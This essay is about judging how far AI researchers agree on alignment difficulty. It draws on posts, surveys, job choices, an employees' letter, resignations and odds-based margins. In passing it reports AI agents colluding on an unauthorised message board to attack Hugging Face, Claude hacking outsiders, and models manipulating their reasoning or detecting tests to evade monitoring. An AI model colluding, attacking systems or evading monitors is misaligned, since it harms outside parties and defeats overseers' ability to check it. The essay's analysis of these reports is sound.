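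Barak and Hubinger seem to disagree about current AI mostly because they have different human supervisors in mind. Barak says we have arguably passed the level at which human supervision can reliably keep AI safe. Hubinger says people can still understand what current models do by reading their output. Barak explained in a reply that on many tasks AI now beats the typical data labeller, the person paid to rate a model's answers. Hubinger is asking whether anyone can check a transcript, and a specialist may be able to when a typical labeller can't.

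Barak worries most that society isn't preparing for AI's use in biological and cyber attacks, for economic disruption or for threats to democracy. Quoting only this would make him sound more pessimistic about alignment than he is.

The main objection in the replies was that Barak had confused detected misalignment with actual misalignment. Developers train away the misbehaviour they can see, so a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. Barak answered that people's everyday experience with models is consistent with the tests. He accepted that observed and actual alignment differ, but thought the gap was limited. He then sketched the alternatives he thought his critics had in mind, in which models will later develop long-term goals and hide them, or have already done so.

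Some of this dispute was about what words meant. Barak used "alignment" to mean that a model generally follows the intent behind its instructions. One critic thought current systems were probably "catastrophically misaligned", but explained that this referred to what they would do after improving themselves for a long time and gaining the power to choose the future. Another reader objected that this is very different from saying they are catastrophically misaligned now. Barak's claim about how models behave now and the critic's claim about what they would become could both be true. The remaining question is whether the first is good evidence against the second, which is close to what Hubinger and Leike disagree about.

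Barak thought the best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so one model could monitor another. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, after exchanging messages on a board nobody had authorised. The attack may not have changed his mind, but we shouldn't use his statement from March as evidence of what he thinks about collusion now.

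### Words for probabilities

Even when two people are clearly discussing the same event, they can use a word like "likely" to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 a group of American intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had understood something much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

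Experiments have found the same problem among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability phrases numerically, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and put numbers on the phrases. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among volunteers who could consult those definitions. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with samples from 24 countries. Readers typically placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the range was printed beside the phrase.

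These readers were not AI researchers, who may be more used to thinking in probabilities. But if we make the same mistake, we will take one researcher's "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended, and another's "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. The two will then seem closer than they are, and we may wrongly conclude that they agree.

The best way to interpret a researcher's words is to find places where the same person also gives numbers. Hubinger says that catastrophic misalignment from pretraining already looked unlikely some years ago, and his estimate in early 2024 was 5% to 10%. He now calls it "increasingly unlikely" and puts it at 1% to 5%. He gives only 20% to 25% to the process that worries him most, so he can find something very worrying without thinking it will probably happen. He also writes that it is "still very possible" that alignment is as hard as Apollo,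 but gives no figure. We could record a wide range for such a phrase and check whether the comparison between the two researchers comes out the same at both ends. If it doesn't, the phrase is too vague to show whether they agree.

### Shared vocabulary

A person can know a specialist term without accepting the theory behind it, or believe the theory without knowing the term. Specialist terms may therefore not be safer to rely on than everyday words, even though they have definitions. Field's survey has examples of both cases. He asked respondents to rate, on five-point scales, their familiarity with terms from machine learning and AI safety and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

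One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but according to his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. The 63% mentioned earlier had at most heard of it, so the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it.

Most respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many of them must have reached a similar conclusion some other way. Among those familiar with the term, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity therefore makes some difference, but someone who uses the term does not necessarily expect AI to seek power.

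Field's two clusters, which he calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, describe only group tendencies, and many of the links between beliefs are modest. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was only -0.23. Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research more often than they reject it. The survey can't establish that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, since people who already doubt the danger have less reason to read about it. Knowing a person's cluster is no substitute for that person's own statement, especially if the person is thought to be an exception.

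People with different views can agree with the same statement. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent, because a danger can be real and still be exaggerated. The respondents also had different dangers in mind. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the most pressing risk today is corporations using AI unethically, and another complained that people think of rogue AI when they should think of slow damage to society. Either could have agreed with Hubinger that catastrophic risk deserves attention while fearing a very different danger from the one he fears.

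### Audience, quotation and official positions

People emphasise different things depending on whom they are trying to persuade. Hubinger adapted his post from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and explained in a reply that its whole point was to warn against concluding too much from Claude's current good behaviour. He had less need to dwell on progress his colleagues could see for themselves. Leike was explaining to the public why he had become more hopeful since writing a worried internal memo earlier in 2025. If each had written for the other's audience, the posts might have sounded more alike. Leike is also among the people Hubinger thanks for discussion and comments, so where they agree, they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

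We should also find out whether a speaker is more guarded in public than in private. According to the Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. This is one former employee's impression. It would justify looking for a person's less formal statements, but not raising everyone's public estimate.

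An accurate quotation can still change the meaning of a statement. Transformer quotes Leike's post to support the hopeful case, because he thinks developers can adapt their safeguards gradually, and later to support the worried case, because developers are still working "on easy mode". The article includes both sides of his view, but a reader who saw only one of the quotations would place him quite differently on Olah's graph.

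A paraphrase can go further than the original, as happened with Hubinger's response to Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes this correctly, but then reports him as saying that the company is not on a path to finding a plan, which turns his uncertainty into a definite claim. The article also leaves out his follow-up, which the Hindustan Times includes, that he thinks the risk from present models is low and is worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Without that follow-up, we might enter the wrong system in the first line of the form.

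In the same post, Hubinger said there was no plan for superintelligence, though ten months earlier he had called using AI to automate alignment research a very good plan. He may have lost confidence in that plan, or he may never have thought that having AI find the solution counted as a plan to solve the problem. On the second reading, he still agrees with Leike about what to do next. We would have to ask him, or find a newer and longer statement, to decide whether he had changed his mind.

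Some statements report an organisation's position. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but switched to "I personally" when he put the chance above 10%. The number is therefore evidence of his own belief, whereas the "we" statement is his report of what his colleagues think. Some authors make the distinction explicit. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that communications staff at both organisations had seen his post but that he was speaking only for himself.

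Companies issue official statements for their own purposes, so a statement may not reflect what an individual researcher there believes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress after Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, the company attributed the incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Calvin says it later backed away from that explanation. An employee who disagreed with the letter might not have said so in public. We shouldn't put the letter's explanation in Hubinger's or Leike's form unless that researcher has endorsed it.

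We should interpret targets with similar care. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever led an OpenAI team that aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability. Leike discussed the plan in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He still recommended a similar plan in 2026, so we can fairly attribute the approach to him. But a person can set a four-year goal while thinking the team will probably miss it, so the deadline is very weak evidence of how hard Leike thought the problem was.

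## Weighing research agendas and jobs at AI laboratories

We often know more about what a researcher works on, and who pays for it, than about what they believe. Their choice of work is weaker evidence of their view than a statement, because skills, funding and the neglect of a topic also influence it. Someone may study how to supervise current chatbots because they have the skills or funding for it, not because they think alignment is fairly easy. Someone else may work on a mathematical theory of minds because few others do, even if they don't think alignment is very hard.

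Some researchers also work on the cases where they could make a difference, even if they think those cases unlikely. In an invented example, Pavel thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is very hard and a 20% chance that it is moderately hard. He can work on a theory of minds, which would help only in the very hard case and would lower the chance of catastrophe there by 0.1 percentage points. Or he can work on supervising chatbots, which would help only in the moderately hard case but would lower the chance there by a whole point. The expected benefits are:

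Theory: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points

Supervision: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points

Pavel chooses to work on supervision, and anyone who inferred his view of alignment from that project would conclude the reverse of what he believes. An optimist might make the opposite choice for a similar reason. If alignment is easy, developers will manage without her, so she may as well prepare for the case where it's hard.

### Likelihood ratios

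How far a choice should change our minds depends on how much more often people with one belief make it than people with the rival belief. Suppose that 40% of researchers who think alignment is very hard choose a certain agenda, and so do 30% of those who think it moderately hard. (These numbers are also invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.30, or 1.33. We use it to update our odds, where odds are a probability divided by its complement:

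new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If we thought a researcher called Quinn equally likely to hold either belief, our odds were 1. Learning that she chose this agenda raises them to 1.33, which is a probability of 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. If we had started at a probability of 20%, we would now be at 25%.

Quinn would have to make eight independent choices, each providing evidence this strong, to raise our estimate from 50% to 90%. But choices are rarely independent. If she joined a laboratory because it had a team working on her agenda, we should count the agenda and the job as one piece of evidence.

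We usually have to guess the two percentages. Replacing the 30% with 20% gives 67% instead of 57%, and replacing it with 45% gives 47%. When reasonable guesses can move our estimate in either direction, we should leave the agenda out. The percentages should also describe people in the same position as Quinn. Suppose she trained as a neuroscientist, and that 80% of neuroscientists who think alignment is very hard study the internal workings of AI, as do 78% of those who think it moderately hard. Learning that Quinn studies them moves our estimate from 50% to less than 51%.

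### Soares's review of other people's plans

After describing the sharp left turn, his predicted jump in AI ability, Soares wrote a second post about whether other researchers' plans would still work after it. By his rough count, four approaches addressed some part of that problem, while nine or more assumed it away or tried to avoid it. He concluded that most of the field was working on something else.

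In some of the disputes in Soares's post, the other side thought alignment was easier than he did, but other disputes are about what a line of work can achieve. The post therefore doesn't necessarily show that most of the field thought alignment was easier than he did.

| Plan | Researcher Soares links to it | Soares's objection | Subject of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the AI with some cleverness about hidden goals, and expect that to work | Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah | A few clever ideas will not be enough | Difficulty |
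| Correct the AI at every step of training until it is both capable and aligned | Vivek Hebbar | Much of its ability will come from outside training | Difficulty |
| Train a second system to report what the first one knows | Ryan Greenblatt | The second system will fail when the first one's abilities jump | Mostly difficulty |
| Develop tools for reading an AI's internal workings | Neel Nanda | Worth doing, but unlikely to get deep enough | What the work can achieve |
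| Find concepts that any mind would share, and use them to understand an AI's | John Wentworth | Aimed at the right problem, but probably rests on a wrong guess | What the work can achieve |
| Build many narrow AI services in place of one general system | Eric Drexler | Either the services will be too weak, or one of them will contain the whole problem | What the work can achieve |
| Get developers or governments to agree not to race | Andrew Critch | Politically out of reach, and would not buy enough time | What the work can achieve |

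Someone could agree with Soares about the technical problem and still choose any of the last four plans. He describes Drexler's plan as an attempt to avoid the problem because it is too hard. Political work makes even more sense for someone who thinks no technical solution will come in time.

The table shows how Soares understood these plans. He made up most of the dialogues in the post, warned that he had probably misunderstood people, and called his version of Ngo and Shah a fairly straw one. The table is therefore a poor basis for filling in Shah's form. Two replies from people whose plans he criticised are better evidence.

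One came from a researcher who had helped write a proposal to make AI systems truthful, which Soares thought missed the hard part altogether. The researcher replied in the comments that the proposal was never meant to solve the hard part. It was written in the hope of building institutions that would leave society better prepared, and of attracting talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. The researcher had a rough sense of a hard problem but did not understand it clearly, and feared that tackling it too early would produce work that missed the point. This researcher may think alignment is as hard as Soares does, but disagrees with him about whether anyone can usefully work on the hard part yet.

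The other reply was from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were training image classifiers to detect when their labels were ambiguous, as with a smiling face that has the word "sad" written on it. Armstrong had written that the first artificial general intelligence might have to be aligned from the start, and Gorman agreed with Soares that aligning it is not just a larger version of making today's systems reliable, even though their agenda looks like that of someone who thinks alignment is an ordinary engineering problem. They worked on classifiers because they wanted something they could test now. Armstrong said that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, perhaps temporarily, run their course.

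Soares's own work would also be a poor guide to his beliefs. He had tried to solve the problem for a few years, failed, and by then returned to it only occasionally. He also mentions that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly every researcher whose work he thought would help with it. If one of them chose a theoretical agenda, the choice might reflect MIRI's view of how hard alignment was more than the researcher's own.

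### The dispute over interpretability

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he wrote that over the past year the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose problems that suited its strengths and bore directly on making advanced AI go well, and it measured progress on test tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought researchers were making plenty of progress towards it, and that understanding a network makes it much easier to find out what is going on when something looks wrong.

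We can't tell from this which of them thinks alignment is harder. It may be Nanda, since he has lost hope in a method that might have solved much of the problem, or it may be Gao, since he isn't satisfied with the simpler methods that Nanda now uses. Since mid-2024, Nanda has become more pessimistic about the ambitious approach and more optimistic about how much the pragmatic one can add, according to the profile *Neel Nanda* from MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor. The first change would make alignment look harder and the second easier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that we need a portfolio of methods and that he doesn't think the situation is completely doomed, which fits most of Olah's graph. He once put 70% on Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty, and we would have to ask him whether that has changed.

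Much of the later argument was also about method. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic work has to compete with cheaper techniques that never look inside the network, so researchers keep whatever improves a score and drop work that might have led to understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against real behaviour, but says both sides miss something. A commenter on Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different things. A researcher who agreed might choose an approach because the other laboratory had dropped it, regardless of how hard they thought alignment was.

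*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* is closer to a dispute about difficulty. It says ambitious interpretability could conceivably produce guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic equivalent would be. Someone who won't call alignment solved without such guarantees has a strict standard of success and will usually think the problem is harder.

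Ngo, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. He favours principled, scientific work over engineering that reduces the risk a little at a time. Shah wrongly inferred from this preference that Ngo believed we must understand intelligence deeply or else everyone dies. Ngo replied that his p(doom) was below 50%.

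Shah was surprised, and listed the evidence that had misled him. Ngo had tried to define alignment research by its scientific approach and its focus on the worst case. He was pursuing what looked to Shah like a high-variance strategy, which people usually justify by a high p(doom), and much of his writing resembled that of people who have one. Shah's guess was reasonable, because he knew the field well, had a good deal of evidence, and Ngo himself agreed that his combination of views was rare. But the purpose of comparing cases is to find such exceptions.

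Shah also argued that the combination was odd in itself. If our survival is in real doubt, many ordinary improvements should help, so someone who thinks they are nearly useless should believe we are almost certainly doomed or almost certainly safe. Ngo thinks engineering might reduce the risk, but only if we get lucky, and that it can also do harm. If so, someone can be unsure whether we will survive and still doubt that any particular piece of engineering will improve the odds. Soares had treated Ngo and Shah as having much the same technical intuitions, but here they disagreed about what engineering can achieve. Their values of *d* might still be close, since we can't infer Ngo's *d* from a p(doom) below 50%.

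### Joining a laboratory

A job at an AI laboratory could be related to a person's view of alignment in four ways. The laboratory may attract or hire people who already hold certain views. Its staff may also change their views after they arrive, see evidence that outsiders can't, or be less free to say what they think. Carlsmith discussed all four when he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help write the document that describes how its AI model Claude should behave.

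Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he put a double-digit probability on technology like Anthropic's destroying the entire future of our species, and thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. His job alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how optimistic he was. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, partly because the work suited his background. His project, a document on how an AI should behave, is also a poor guide to where he sees the danger. He gave some weight to the objection that most of the risk comes from AIs that would disobey any such document, however well written. He thought the document could still matter, including for other dangers such as people using AI to seize power.

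He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety, which might suggest that its staff are unusually worried about alignment. But his impression before he started was that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, including its leaders. If we filled in his form with his colleagues' average view, we would make him seem too optimistic.

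Carlsmith also expected to be susceptible to influence from working at the company. A company can be an echo chamber, and owning its shares gives employees a reason to avoid conclusions that would hurt its business. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to make sure he could afford to leave. We can look for such influence by comparing what someone wrote before and after joining. This should be easier with Carlsmith, who published a lot before he joined, than with someone whose first public statement came from inside a laboratory.

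Private information makes the comparison more complicated. Suppose Rosa, who works at a laboratory, has seen an unreleased model deceive its testers, and Stefan, who works at a university, has not. If they give the same *d*, they agree today, but Stefan may raise his when the laboratory publishes the result. If they give different values, they may be reasoning in the same way from different evidence. (Rosa and Stefan are invented.)

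We can't read much into what an employee leaves unsaid, because employees face limits on what they can say. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for writing about his work at Anthropic, but could write freely about other topics if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He noted that informal pressure could still affect what he said. Others have had less freedom. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies.

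### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, directs research meant to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a post about how AI was speeding up its research. Pachocki published an essay about the growing dangers at the same time. The headline of a news report by Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, contrasts the two.

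In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives two reasons for the work. He thinks pursuing self-improvement is the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier. He also thinks we will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, and calls this the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly. Neither reason requires alignment to be easy. Someone who thought it was very hard and expected careless rivals to build dangerous systems could accept both, although they would also worry about the systems built for defence. Pachocki adds that faster deep learning research isn't necessarily what researchers should collectively choose, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

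We could not tell from his position alone whether he thinks alignment is closer to a steam engine or to Apollo. We learn much more from what he writes. He thinks the central difficulty is making sure an AI keeps human values in situations unlike its training, whether or not it thinks people are watching. There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company's tests show that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down. He considers these problems "not necessarily insurmountable".

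His view therefore falls between the two ends of Olah's graph, where alignment is either trivial or impossible. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, but he hopes to work on alignment with an automated researcher. He gives no number for *d*, which could be anything from perhaps 10% to well over half. The essay describes his employer's strategy and is on its website, so it may not contain everything he thinks.

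He also expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur, because a very capable agent trained to do harm will probably go beyond what its operator intended. Someone who agrees may have no clear answer when asked which of the two is worse.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and more people signed later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

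The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, collected some of their reasons:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate a slowdown to survive.
- Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.
- Neel Nanda thinks that a change of pace may be needed and will take preparation.
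- An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping, and thinks alignment needs continual investment because nobody can solve it once and for all.
- Micah Carroll of OpenAI worries that efforts to limit both misuse and misalignment will fall behind.
- A Google DeepMind researcher called Xerxes points out that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

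Only viemccoy and Xerxes say much about the technical problem. Gao could think that alignment is moderately hard but takes longer than the race allows, and Carroll's reason would apply even if he feared misuse more than misalignment. Gao and Nanda both signed, although they disagree about interpretability. The signatories call losing control "a real risk", so signing would be strange for someone who thinks developers will keep control of their systems however fast they move, but it is compatible with almost any other view of alignment.

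Mowshowitz says the statement was deliberately broad, and he approves of that. Soares, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, thought it too soft. He thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" can refer either to models that break out of test environments today or to future AI that replaces humanity, so people with very different fears can sign. O'Callahan (2026) says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere. But people can sincerely agree with the statement and still hold very different values of *d*.

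Not signing is even weaker evidence, because most people don't sign things, whatever they believe. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the day of publication, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, in which signatures amounted to 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of employees who think alignment is very hard signed, and 4% of the rest did, then signing would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. It would raise the probability that an employee thinks alignment is very hard from 50% to 71%. Not signing would have a ratio of 0.90 / 0.96 and would lower that probability from 50% to only 48%.

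Signing also cost little, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it himself.

### Resignations

Quitting can cost far more than signing. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and in Axios's *Scoop* (2026) he says he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. That makes it hard to believe he was only looking for attention or a better job, especially since The Next Web reports that he was leaving the industry.

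We can infer from what he gave up that he felt strongly, but we still need to know what about. Most of his stated reasons concern the race between AI companies. In a report by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he says that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed how high the stakes are, and that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel they must win the race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race eventually will. He also said that models are becoming harder to monitor and can detect when someone is testing them.

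The remark about monitoring is about the technical problem, while the rest is about what Carlsmith calls competence. Coxon could think that alignment is extraordinarily hard, or that it would be manageable if companies took their time, but he very probably doesn't think they are on course to solve it at their present speed. So we can reasonably infer a high *d*, but not which of these technical views he holds.

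Two colleagues who work on safety, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, broadly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them. He said he does his research there because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely. Coxon had trained models to be more capable, so he may have thought that his own work made things worse. If so, the three could have the same *d*, and their different jobs would explain why only Coxon resigned.

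Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at the leading laboratories since 2023. Those laboratories employ tens of thousands of people, nearly all of whom stayed, so someone's decision to stay is almost no evidence of how hard they think alignment is.

A resignation without a clear reason is hard to use as evidence of how difficult a researcher thinks alignment is. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* describes an Anthropic researcher, Sharma, who left with a warning that the world was in peril and a plan to study poetry and become invisible for a while. The article also raises the possibility that his shares had just vested. Sharma may have been thinking of misaligned AI, misuse, or something that had little to do with either.

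### When a choice is good evidence

A choice is most informative when it required a sacrifice, when the person explained it, and when someone with the rival belief would have been unlikely to make it. The last condition describes the likelihood ratio, and the other two help because they affect that ratio. A choice that required a sacrifice is harder to attribute to convenience, and from the explanation we can learn which beliefs to compare.

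The likelihood ratio can be large for one pair of beliefs and close to 1 for another. Suppose that one in a hundred laboratory researchers who think companies are failing at alignment would resign as Coxon did, and one in a thousand of those who think companies are succeeding. The ratio is then 10, so if we started at 50%, his resignation would raise our probability that he thinks they are failing to 91%. But if people who blame the technical problem are just as likely to resign as people who blame the race, his resignation doesn't change our probability for which of the two he blames. Similarly, the change of direction by Nanda's team is good evidence that he had lost confidence in ambitious interpretability, because people seldom abandon a programme they expect to succeed, but it is poor evidence about his *d*.

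Once someone has explained a choice, most of the information is in the explanation. We should enter Coxon's claim about monitoring in his form as a statement from September 2026, and treat the shares he gave up as a reason to think he meant it. Counting his resignation as separate evidence that he finds alignment hard would count the same belief twice. Similarly, we can't use a researcher's agenda on misuse as evidence that they think alignment is easy if we are trying to test whether the two are linked.

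## Deciding how close two views must be to count as shared

Two researchers will hardly ever give exactly the same *d*, the chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned, so anyone who says they agree is allowing for some difference. We should write down how much difference to allow before we look at their estimates, because someone who wants them to agree, and already knows that one says 20% and the other 40%, can easily call 20 points a small gap.

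### Finding no difference

If we read everything two researchers have published and find no difference between their views of alignment, they may agree, or they may have published too little for a difference to show.

Statisticians face the same problem when comparing two groups. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the groups did not differ. When the data are unsurprising, researchers often conclude that there is no difference, although a small study could easily have missed one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all based that conclusion on a test that had failed to find an effect.

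An equivalence test starts by assuming that the groups differ by enough to matter, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference worth caring about, then calculates a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of differences compatible with the data. The researcher can call the groups equivalent only if every difference in that interval is smaller than the chosen one, in either direction.

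In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers want to show that tiring people by having them carry heavy boxes does not affect their mood. They decide that a difference of half a point on the mood scale would matter. With 15 people in each group, the tired group scores 0.32 points lower, and the confidence interval runs from 0.99 lower to 0.35 higher. The interval includes zero, so the researchers have not shown a difference. But it also includes differences larger than half a point, so they have not shown equivalence either. With 200 people in each group and the same average scores, the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.14 points lower, just inside the half-point margin. The researchers could then say that carrying the boxes does affect mood, but too little to matter.

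We can't run this test on two people who have given one figure each, but we can borrow its reasoning. For each researcher, we write down the lowest and highest *d* that their statements allow, and then compare the two ranges:

- If even the two most distant values are within the margin, the researchers agree.
- If even the two closest values are outside it, they disagree.
- Otherwise, we don't know.

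Many pairs will end up in the last group. They can't be part of a case comparison, because its first premise is that the two people agree.

### Why the margin should be in odds

Neither a fixed margin nor a fixed ratio works across the whole scale when comparing two researchers' probabilities that alignment fails. A margin of five percentage points treats 1% and 6% as being as close as 50% and 55%, although moving from 1% to 6% multiplies the estimated risk by six and moving from 50% to 55% barely changes it. A ratio avoids that problem but understates differences near 100%. The ratio between 99% and 90% is only 1.1, although the first researcher gives alignment a 1% chance of succeeding and the second gives it 10%.

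Odds avoid both problems. They also give the same answer whether we ask about success or failure, since the odds of one are the inverse of the odds of the other. With a margin of a factor of two, we find the values compatible with 30% like this:

odds of 30% = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

half of that = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 18%

double that = 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%

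The same margin gives narrower ranges, in percentage points, near the ends of the scale.

| Stated *d* | Compatible values |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% to 2% |
| 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 30% | 18% to 46% |
| 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 99% | 98% to 99.5% |

A margin in odds also measures how much evidence separates two people. If their odds differ by a factor of two, the person with the lower estimate would reach the other's after seeing one result with a likelihood ratio of 2. One of two reasonable people could easily have seen such a result when the other hasn't. By this measure, 20% and 70%, which differ by a factor of 9, are slightly closer together than 90% and 99%, which differ by a factor of 11.

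Using a factor of two in the odds is a convention. A factor of four would count 30% and 63% as the same view, which few people would accept. A factor of 1.5 would match 30% only with estimates from 22% to 39%, and most people's estimates are probably not that precise.

The margin applies to one pair at a time. Both 18% and 46% are within the margin of 30%, but their odds differ by a factor of about four, so we can't show that two people agree by finding a third who agrees with both.

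Odds are less suitable for judging consequences. In the formula *b* × *d* × *c*, the risk is proportional to *d*, so raising *d* from 90% to 99% increases the risk by only a tenth. But a person at 46% sees about one and a half times as much risk as a person at 30%, if they agree about everything else. Two views can therefore pass as shared and still lead to different rankings, so we have to check the ranking separately.

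### How steady one person's figure is

Before comparing two people, it helps to know how closely one person agrees with himself or herself. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, analysed four experiments in which participants answered every question three times. One experiment was about future events that can happen only once, such as an early general election in Britain. The answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends. For these one-off events, the curve that best fits the data is

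variance = 0.156 × *m* × (1 − *m*) − 0.006

where *m* is the average of a person's answers to a question. At an average of 30%, the variance is about 0.027, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 16 percentage points. It would be quite ordinary for this person to say 14% on one occasion and 46% on another. By a rough calculation, at least half of all pairs of answers from such a person would differ by more than a factor of two in odds.

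Even experts' answers can change over time, though a researcher who has thought about alignment for years is probably steadier than someone answering dozens of questions in an experiment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that his own numbers change from day to day. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes sending four experts the same questionnaire again after four and a half months. Three replied, and their reliability score was 0.22, where 0.6 would count as moderate. With so few people, the true score could be almost anything, but one expert skipped questions and the other two gave some answers that contradicted their other answers.

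Some changes of this kind are corrections. Good Judgment's *Technical White Paper* (2022) examined 1,921 cases in which a forecaster revised a forecast within 30 days. Accuracy improved most when the revision came on the same day, and the forecasters' comments suggest that this was partly because they were fixing mistakes. All of these forecasters chose to revise, so we can't infer how often a first answer is wrong. Still, we should allow a wider range around a number somebody gave on the spot in a podcast than around one they had a chance to reconsider.

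Sundh and colleagues also found that answers shift towards the middle of the scale, as if people were allowing for having thought of only a few cases. The shift they estimate for one-off events is small, but it can make two low probabilities look much closer than they are. If it applied to researchers, two people whose underlying beliefs were 1% and 5% would on average say about 5% and 9%. Their stated odds would differ by a factor of less than two, although their underlying odds differ by a factor of about five.

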